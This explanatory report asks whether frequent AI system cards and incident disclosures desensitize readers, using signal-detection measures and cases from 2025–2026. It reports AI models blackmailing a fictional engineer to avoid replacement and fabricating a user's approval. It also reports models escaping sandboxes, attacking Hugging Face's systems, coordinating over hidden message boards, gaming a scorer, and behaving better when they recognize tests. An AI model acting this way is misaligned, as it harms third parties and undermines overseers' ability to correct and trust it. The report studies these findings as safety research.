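# Whether repeated disclosures of AI incidents desensitize readers and regulators

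## What AI developers disclose and what desensitization means

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a system card with each major release. This technical document describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, which risks the company sees and how the model misbehaved during development. Some of the misbehaviour is alarming. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test, and later disclosures have covered deception and escapes from test environments. New cards now appear every few weeks, which raises the worry, familiar from hospitals and weather offices, that people who hear many warnings may stop responding to them.

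A weaker response to incident reports can be reasonable. Someone who has read twenty reports may have learned that eighteen of them described minor incidents. The weaker response becomes a problem when that person also ignores the two serious ones.

### System cards and their readers

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the system card to the model card, a short sheet that gave a trained model's intended use, its evaluation data and the ethical points a user should know. A system card also covers the safeguards and monitoring around the model, and it presents the developer's public case for the release. System cards are also far longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, in 2025, had 124 pages, and its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, had 319.

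OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publish system cards, but the contents differ, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Meta wrote its 22 cards largely to explain to ordinary Facebook and Instagram users how those services rank posts. Google relies on model cards and separate safety documents, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as uneven. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to the trade-press article *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*.

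Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and it published four in the twelve weeks from 9 June to 1 September 2026. The first was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, followed by the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The last was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long and covers seven subjects, including biological weapons and the model's welfare.

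Companies publish cards to inform users, regulators and outside researchers, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The people who visibly work through them are specialists. One reviewer on the online forum LessWrong goes through Anthropic's cards section by section, and researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, have compared five of them with cards from OpenAI and Google. Journalists pass findings on to everyone else. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), an article on the technology site eWeek, drew on OpenAI's own safety disclosures to report that the company's new model had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

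This chain matters for desensitization because a response can fail at any link. If editors tire of the subject, the public has less to react to, even though people are no harder to alarm. Officials may also see material that nobody else does. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that some disclosures might be confidential. A regulator's silence about a published card is therefore poor evidence of indifference.

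### Staged tests and incidents in the world

In a staged test, researchers put the model in a situation they have built and record what it does, which shows what it will do under those conditions. An incident is an event that nobody staged, either in ordinary use or in a test that researchers lost control of.

The September card reports both test results and real events. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which AI systems put Fable 5.1 through invented scenarios and graded its conduct. It also monitored its staff's use of the model, and found that Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

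A third item falls between the two. An outside partner was testing the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and in one of thousands of trials the model used a compiler to read files outside it. The partner had set up the test but hadn't planned the escape. Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised another company's working systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on that event, known as the Hugging Face incident.

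Proposals for official reporting tend to concern incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system through which developers and users would report harmful events after a model's release, and it cites aviation's confidential reporting scheme as a precedent. System cards mix the two kinds of finding and include much that is minor. Anthropic acknowledges that testing any advanced model turns up many small incidents, and writes that it has "erred on the side of reporting" them. That policy is defensible for a company suspected of hiding things, but it leaves readers to separate the important findings from the minor ones.

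### Five reasons a response can fall

*Habituation* is a decline in response to a stimulus caused by repetition alone, whether or not the stimulus was accurate. System cards contain plenty of repetition. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, the company described its safety approach as "largely the same" as in the two previous cards. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of the disclaimers that chatbots attach to their answers, raises the possibility that standard wording causes habituation. Habituated readers would respond less even if every earlier warning had proved right, and their response would recover if the publisher changed the look or wording of the warning without changing the facts.

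In the *cry-wolf effect*, readers notice a warning but no longer believe it, because no harm followed the source's earlier warnings. Belief should therefore fall as apparent false alarms accumulate, and only for that source. A reader who discounts a developer's finding would still take the same finding seriously from a government laboratory. Rewording the warnings would not restore belief, though a warning that came true might help a great deal.

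A report that a model blackmailed someone in a staged test describes what the model did in an invented scenario. It does not predict that models will blackmail people in real use, so a year without such incidents does not refute it. Readers who took the report as a prediction will still count it as a false alarm.

*Overload* occurs when a document takes more time to read than the reader has, so the reader never reaches the serious item. It requires no change of attitude. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the LessWrong reviewer admits that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". The sign of overload is that newcomers miss the item as often as veterans do, and that either would react if shown the right page.

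The evidence on how much a long system card hides is mixed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". But Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, was circulating an awkward passage from the same card the day after its release. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop rival frontier models, and that users would have no way of knowing when this had happened. Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* picked out the same passage and placed it "under the fold". Two days after release, Anthropic had changed the safeguard and amended the card. So the card's 319 pages did not keep specialists from noticing that passage. However, it concerned their own work, and they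 might have been less motivated to look for a decline in a safety score.

*Normalization of deviance* happens inside organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term, in a study of NASA, for an organization's slow acceptance as normal of what it once treated as a warning sign. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to it, and they name four mechanisms:

- commercial pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution;
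- each release without a disaster passes for evidence of safety;
- the division of labour keeps warnings away from the people who decide;
- outside oversight loses its independence.

Their case rests on an analogy with three well-documented disasters, and they concede that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

People in a drifting organization may keep noticing and recording an anomaly but classify it as less serious. The drift is visible in the written standard when the same behaviour gets a milder label without new evidence to justify it. One entry in Anthropic's September card runs against drift, because the company cited recent incidents and raised its rating of the risk of a misaligned model causing catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It also rated the compiler escape as low in severity. Its stated reasons included that the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside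 the evaluation. Outsiders can compare those reasons with earlier and later cards to see whether the standard has changed.

*Recalibration* means that people respond less to minor disclosures but just as strongly to serious ones, because they have learned which reports matter. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* offers a limited example. Because cards are "now frequent", the reviewer concentrates on what has changed, and separates understandable failures, whose rate should not be zero, from failures where every instance is a problem. The reviewer treats the misstated user approvals as the more serious kind, even though they are rare, and also notices the one-word change in the risk rating. However, this is a single, unusually devoted reader, and concentrating on changes would overlook a serious problem that stays the same from card to card.

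Several of these processes can affect the same person at once. The outcome to worry about is harmful desensitization, in which earlier disclosures weaken the response to later, serious ones. By that definition, a first-time reader who gives up on page 90 is overloaded rather than desensitized, because no earlier disclosure weakened their response.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Telling recalibration from harmful desensitization takes two numbers. Suppose that a panel has sorted a set of reports into serious and minor before anyone else reads them. A reader's hit rate, H, is the share of the serious reports to which the reader responds. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the minor reports to which the same reader responds. (A false alarm in this sense is the reader's error. The report itself may be entirely true.) A standard measure of how well the reader tells the two kinds apart is

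d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on the bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

In the model behind the formula, every report gives the reader an impression of how serious it is. Serious reports make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from the two kinds of report overlap a lot. The reader responds when an impression passes their own threshold. If the impressions from each kind form a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. Raising the threshold lowers both H and F but doesn't change d′.

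A hypothetical reader who at first responds to 90% of serious reports and 60% of minor ones might change in two ways.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| After recalibration | 85% | 20% | 1.04 | −0.84 | 1.88 |
| After harmful desensitization | 40% | 10% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 |

The recalibrated reader has stopped reacting to trivial reports and still catches nearly every serious one. The desensitized reader can tell serious reports from minor ones exactly as well as before, but the threshold for responding has risen by about one and a half standard deviations, so six in ten serious reports now get no response. An unchanged d′ is therefore not reassuring on its own and has to be read together with H. It also doesn't reflect how much each kind of error matters. The recalibrated reader's H fell by five points, which may be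 too much if a single missed report could concern a catastrophe.

Suppose that ten reports in every hundred are serious. At first the reader responds to 63 of the hundred. After recalibration the figure is 26.5, and after harmful desensitization it is 13. A survey of average concern would show a steep fall in both cases. But someone who responds to 40% of serious reports and 25% of minor ones would also average 26.5 responses, like the recalibrated reader, with a d′ of only 0.42. Average concern alone therefore cannot show whether people have recalibrated or become harmfully desensitized.

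The measure is difficult to apply to AI disclosures for two practical reasons. First, what counts as a response depends on the audience, since a reviewer flags an item, a newspaper runs a story, and a regulator opens an inquiry. Second, there is no agreed list of which disclosures were serious. Both problems are milder in fields where the outcome of an alert soon becomes known. Researchers in those fields can also calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to need action. It describes the alerts as a whole rather than the person receiving them.

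### The state of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no known study has directly tested repeated exposure to AI system cards by giving the same people a series of cards and measuring how their responses to serious and minor findings changed.

The experiments closest to testing desensitization expose readers only once. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read a packet of texts. Most of the packets tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change opinions, and the descriptions made no substantial difference. A separate group of 97 read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and their views shifted substantially. A single exposure to alarming text can evidently change people's views. Repeated exposure could weaken that effect, but the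 experiment did not test this.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book, co-written by Soares, that warns of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The increase was largest among people new to the topic. Those already familiar with it could have moved less because they were habituated to such warnings, or because they already accepted the argument and had less room to raise their estimates. The attendees also chose to come, so they may not be representative of other audiences.

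*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Both their negative and positive attitudes to AI declined, while their self-assessed dependence on it rose. These results fit a general cooling of feeling about AI as it became ordinary at least as well as they fit any effect of warnings, and the averages cannot separate the two explanations. The decline in negative attitudes would look like fading alarm only if taken alone.

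*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a better design for a related problem, in which people make decisions with the help of a software tool. It splits the tool's total effect at a given time (τ) into an immediate effect (δ) and a "habituation effect" from earlier exposure (Δ), so that τ = δ + Δ. This "habituation" is broader than the kind defined above because Δ can reflect an improvement. With practice, people may follow the tool more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

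A version of the experiment for system cards would give some readers a long series of cards and others none, then show everyone the same pre-sorted findings. A lower H among the practised readers would indicate harmful desensitization, whereas a lower F with H unchanged would indicate recalibration. The experiment would have to assign readers to the two groups at random, because people who choose to read twenty system cards differ from people who have never opened one.

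## Alarming findings in Anthropic's system cards, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reports its models' misbehaviour at greater length than other developers do, so its system cards are useful for studying how people respond when similar findings recur. In the most famous finding, a model blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. News outlets have covered that result repeatedly since May 2025, even after Anthropic's newer models stopped resorting to blackmail. Another finding, that models recognize when someone is testing them, has recurred in successive cards. It has drawn attention mostly from specialists, although it casts doubt on many of the other results.

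### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, a search for signs that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. In one group of tests, researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

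The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system's values differed.

Anthropic noted that its researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic also called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones.

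The 84% is the rate of blackmail in a scenario built to produce it, while "rare" describes the model's conduct over a much wider range of tests. Neither measures behaviour in ordinary use. Readers need both, because the 84% alone makes the model seem more dangerous than the evidence suggests, and "rare" alone leaves out how reliably the wrong circumstances led to blackmail.

Anthropic's "most concerning issues" with Claude Opus 4 involved obedience to harmful instructions, not blackmail. An early version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and it believed it had largely fixed the problem before release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested an early version and advised against deploying it at all. Anthropic concluded that, in the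 finished model, these concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

Press coverage focused on blackmail. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) both appeared the day after the release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure in its headline and assured readers that the story wasn't clickbait. Among bloggers, Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, was alarmed by the card's own subheading, while Willison quoted long passages and called the document "so much fun".

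That choice is defensible, since the blackmail persisted in the model Anthropic released and the worst of the obedience problem did not. But the blackmail was also much easier to retell, and Anthropic's researchers had wanted a result like that. In March 2026 Willison reposted a remark that one of them had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, that the point of the exercise was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Critics say, more harshly, that such findings are marketing. The volume of coverage is therefore a poor guide to how serious a finding is, and anyone checking whether the press still responds to serious findings needs another way to identify them.

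In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, "Agentic Misalignment", which put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. VentureBeat reported these blackmail rates:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In these runs, Opus 4 faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, so its 96% rate doesn't mean that the model had got worse since May. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was a partial exception. According to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, it never blackmailed anyone under the basic instructions but did so in 12% of runs after a small change to them.

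The researchers also told the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, which reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In an even more contrived scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die in a server room. The researchers told VentureBeat that they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

Readers who had followed the May story learned in June that the behaviour wasn't limited to one company's model, so renewed alarm was a reasonable response. Similar headlines can report new information, which makes it hard to say what a habituated response to them would look like.

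### The story returns

In February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI posted a short clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at the 2025 Sydney Dialogue, a security conference. McGregor said that a model has "extreme reactions" when told it will be shut off, and might blackmail the engineer responsible. The host asked whether it had also been ready to kill someone, and McGregor said yes. According to Green, the clip received 3.7 million views.

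NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the clip as "a startling new revelation", but Anthropic had published the blackmail result about nine months earlier. The mention of killing seems to refer to the server-room scenario, which was also public by June 2025.

The revival came without any new research, after the material moved from a technical document to a video clip of an executive answering a blunt question. An organization that wanted people to see the clip had supplied it. The timing also helped, because people who saw the clip were probably already reading about AI safety. Two days before one widely shared copy appeared, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". *One week in AI safety* (2026), a blog post from the same week, listed his resignation alongside the news that half of the co-founders of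 xAI, another AI developer, had now left.

Green argues that plain speech turned a footnote into a crisis. The point about plain speech is persuasive, but the result was not a footnote, since it had made headlines within a day of its publication. Most people who saw the clip had probably missed or forgotten the earlier coverage.

The revival after nine months is compatible with habituation among people who follow the subject closely, although the simplest version of habituation predicts a weaker response the second time and this response was strong. People hearing of something for the first time can't be habituated to it, and nobody knows how many of the 3.7 million views came from such people. Habituation also tends to wear off during a break, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery, and it can end when the stimulus changes, as this one had. The episode is much harder to reconcile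 with the stronger idea that the public as a whole had stopped reacting to AI misbehaviour by early 2026.

The alarm was also out of date. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on the test, meaning that none had blackmailed anyone. By the time the clip spread, Anthropic's newest models had been passing the test for about four months.

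How reassuring the perfect scores are depends on how Anthropic obtained them. Its researchers first trained a model on examples of good conduct in scenarios very like the test, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They then tried examples less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the data and also improved the model's conduct in a broader set of tests.

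How a developer lowers the blackmail rate matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial scenarios of this kind, also reached a rate near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A developer can evidently lower the score on a famous test without improving behaviour elsewhere to the same degree. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. Readers have good reason to stop worrying about blackmail in this particular scenario, but the score alone doesn't justify relaxing about the wider risks it was meant to represent.

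News coverage continued after the good result. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) led with the explanation that Claude had picked up the behaviour from fiction. Blackmail returned to the news in October 2026, when *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for a sale of shares described it as a risk that future models might pose.

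Other staged tests were still making news. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) reported in July that Claude had overruled a fictional chief executive of Anthropic and helped an employee blow the whistle. In their opening summary, the journalists questioned what such deliberately constructed scenarios can prove. Recalibration in a newsroom would look roughly like this, with the story still running and the caveat near the top. But this is only one article, and some of the coverage in 2025 had already told readers that the test was fictional.

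The comparison between these rounds of coverage has to be qualitative, because view counts exist only for scattered posts. Fortune (2026) gives three such counts, all for posts by researchers who resigned with a warning:

| Post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

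The third figure makes it very difficult to argue that the public was tiring of such warnings, although the earlier figures might have suggested this in the spring of 2026. Still, the counting periods differ, a resignation is not an incident disclosure, and Coxon's post followed a summer of real incidents, including the one at OpenAI in July. The counts also can't show whether any individual reader had become less responsive.

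### Claude Mythos Preview and the risk ratings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model so far, but decided against releasing the model to the general public. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), a blogger's summary of the card, attributes the decision to fear of what would happen if everyone had access to the model's cybersecurity abilities.

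Anthropic wrote in the card that the model had shown "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in testing and early internal use, so its staff had given it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. But on the rare occasions when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model had apparently concealed that they had done this.

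*Overview*, a wiki guide to the card, describes Mythos Preview as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one posing the greatest alignment risk. According to the guide, the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. The two descriptions can both be true, because total risk also depends on how often people use a model and how much damage each failure can do. If people gave the model ten times as many tasks and each failure could do five times as much damage, the expected harm would rise by more than half, even though the rate fell by a factor of about 31.

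This makes it harder to learn from experience which reports matter. A reader who follows the average scores from card to card sees steady improvement and has a sensible reason to relax, but the danger Anthropic described in April lay in a small number of failures that barely affect the average. Anthropic did publish a separate document on that risk the same day, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), so interested readers did not have to extract the information from the 244-page system card.

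The blogger began with a comparison to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 on safety grounds. The comparison could lead readers to suspect a company of crying wolf, but withholding a product costs the company money, which readers can treat as some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had published the Opus 4 card alongside the model's launch, so readers had no such evidence in that case.

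After April, Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk rose in small steps from "very low" to "low". In the Claude Sonnet 5 card of 30 June, Anthropic rated the model's risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. On 24 July it reported that Claude Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, whose risk it had also rated very low. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" on 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, it wrote that the risk "remains" low and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasons.

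The September change from "very low" to "low" would be easy to miss because both terms sound reassuring, and by the second card with the new wording, "low" had become the baseline. A specialist who reads every card will notice the change, but someone who reads one card a year will see only that the risk is low.

### Models that recognize tests

A test of an AI model is less informative if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic has checked for this in each system card for which figures are available, but it has changed its method of measurement between cards.

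For the Opus 4 card, researchers ran a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) over 414 transcripts of simulated conversations. It flagged five in which the model seemed to remark that the situation was a test or a fiction. Anthropic noted that such remarks nearly always came late in a conversation, after the researchers had seen how the model behaved, and concluded that they were rare enough for the tests to remain useful.

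By 2026 Anthropic was also examining the models' internal activity, which can reveal that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The 2026 figures below come from the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

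| Model | Transcripts with a remark about being in a test | Transcripts where recognition shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 of 414 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | 43% |

The table's recognition rates of about 1% and 43% can't be compared directly, because the older measure counted only recognition that a model stated openly, while the newer one also counts silent recognition. On the newer measure, recognition rose from 32% to 43% in under four months, with most of the increase between the last two measurements.

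The more important question is whether Claude behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the June 2025 study, researchers asked Claude to judge whether each scenario was real. According to VentureBeat, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. Because Claude sorted the runs itself, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A small experiment in November 2026 avoided this difficulty by controlling what the models were told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the models a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested the line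 in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more generally, low rates of misbehaviour in the newest models' tests will be weaker evidence about ordinary use than the same rates were a few months earlier.

That concern also applies to the perfect scores on blackmail, because the scenario is among the most widely described tests in the field and models learn from text on the internet. Anthropic had already run into this problem with its research on models that fake good behaviour. About 150,000 published transcripts from that research ended up in Opus 4's training data, and an early version of the model began to repeat details from them, so the company could no longer rely on related tests.

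Anthropic has described test recognition in more serious terms over time. In May 2025 it considered the problem rare. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among the limitations of the company's risk assessment that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe" (p. 68). In a separate complaint about the November card, cheema found the wording around the 43% figure confusing and objected that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how recognition had changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell how much less to trust the tests.

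General news coverage of the November release was mostly about topics other than safety. Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opened with coding, science and a lower price and discussed safety further down. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, had a similar emphasis. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) began with the upgrades, price and speed, then covered a recent report by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

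Set beside the blackmail headlines of May 2025, this coverage could pass for desensitization. I doubt that it is good evidence of it.

Models' ability to recognize tests was not the headline in 2025 either, so coverage of it had little room to decline. It is also harder to explain than blackmail over an engineer's affair. A fair comparison would need the same outlets covering two similarly dramatic and serious findings a year apart.

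The most devoted readers have changed how they read without losing interest. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the LessWrong reviewer of the two previous Fable cards again covers mainly what is new. But one section heading accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about a risk from AI autonomy, which suggests the reviewer has not become desensitized.

### The length of the cards

In little more than a year, Anthropic's system cards grew from 124 pages for Opus 4 to 244 for Mythos Preview and 319 for Fable 5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 was 77 pages and Google's for Gemini 3 was 26, according to a discussion in July 2026. At two minutes a page, the Fable 5 card would take more than ten hours to read, the GPT-5.6 card about two and a half hours, and the Gemini 3 card less than one hour.

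Long cards have advantages. Fortune (May 2025) contrasted Anthropic's full report with those of Google and OpenAI, whose recent cards had come late or not at all. Detail also lets outsiders check a developer's conclusions. Readers needed the caveats in the Opus 4 card to explain why 84% was not a forecast, and cheema could notice the jump in test recognition only because Anthropic had repeated the measurement.

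Green describes the Opus 4 card as transparency that works in practice as obscurity, because most of Claude's users will never read it. They surely won't, but they didn't need to read it to hear about the blackmail, which journalists found on page 28 and reported the next day. The card's length is more likely to hide findings that are serious but dull. A journalist skimming for a story will stop at "opportunistic blackmail" and may well pass over a change in how often a model recognizes tests.

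Anthropic now reports some alarming findings earlier in its system cards. The abstract of the Opus 4 card listed the kinds of test but gave no alarming results. On page 3 of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. On page 3 of the Opus 5.5 card, it reported that, in tests without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model had refused malicious security requests less often than any other model it evaluated. A reader with ten minutes would find both disclosures, but the summaries are dense and mix declines with improvements and unchanged results, so the reader still has to judge which findings matter.

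Long documents are also harder to keep accurate. Anthropic published corrected figures for one Opus 4 coding test on 5 August 2025, in a supplement for the next model, but didn't correct the original card until 2 September. It amended the Mythos Preview card a day after publication, partly to remove a quotation from a different model. The errors were minor, and Anthropic recorded the corrections at the front of each card.

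## The Hugging Face incident and the response of governments in 2026

Most of the misbehaviour reported in system cards happens in tests that the developer controls. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a hacking test it was running on its own computers. The AI agents taking the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. New accounts of the attack came out for weeks, while Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed incidents of their own.

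Officials stayed interested as the disclosures accumulated, and in California their response grew stronger until at least November. But the state's emergency office, which receives reports of serious AI incidents under a law known as SB 53, decided that the law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The wording of the law explains most of that decision, which could otherwise be mistaken for indifference.

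### How the incident became public

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems and that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. The company's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It didn't know whose model was responsible.

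OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. It had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were working in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

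Within three days AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, as Fortune (2026) reported. More came out in stages, from OpenAI and from others.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also entered four accounts on other online services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests |
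| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had left one another messages, and the activity went back to May |
| 5 August | Meta | Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organization's systems during a test |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen early signs in late May |
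| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face |
| 4 September | Reuters | In May, agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website |

The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts and six days on its premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators found that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

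The investigators also found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. This corrected a widespread belief about the motive. In July OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The contrast overstates how much the known scale had grown, because OpenAI had named two models in July, and a company can run thousands of agents on a single model. Hugging Face had also mentioned a "swarm" in its first notice. But in July nobody outside OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents had coordinated with one another, or that the trouble had begun two months before the attack.

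The later accounts therefore contained new and more serious information. A reader whose concern rose between July and September could simply have been responding to that information, so the sequence is a poor test of habituation.

The incidents at other organizations come closer to repetition. All four cases, including OpenAI's, involved unauthorized actions on real systems, but only OpenAI's showed models defeating containment that its staff believed was working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left internet access open. Meta also blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, and the British institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

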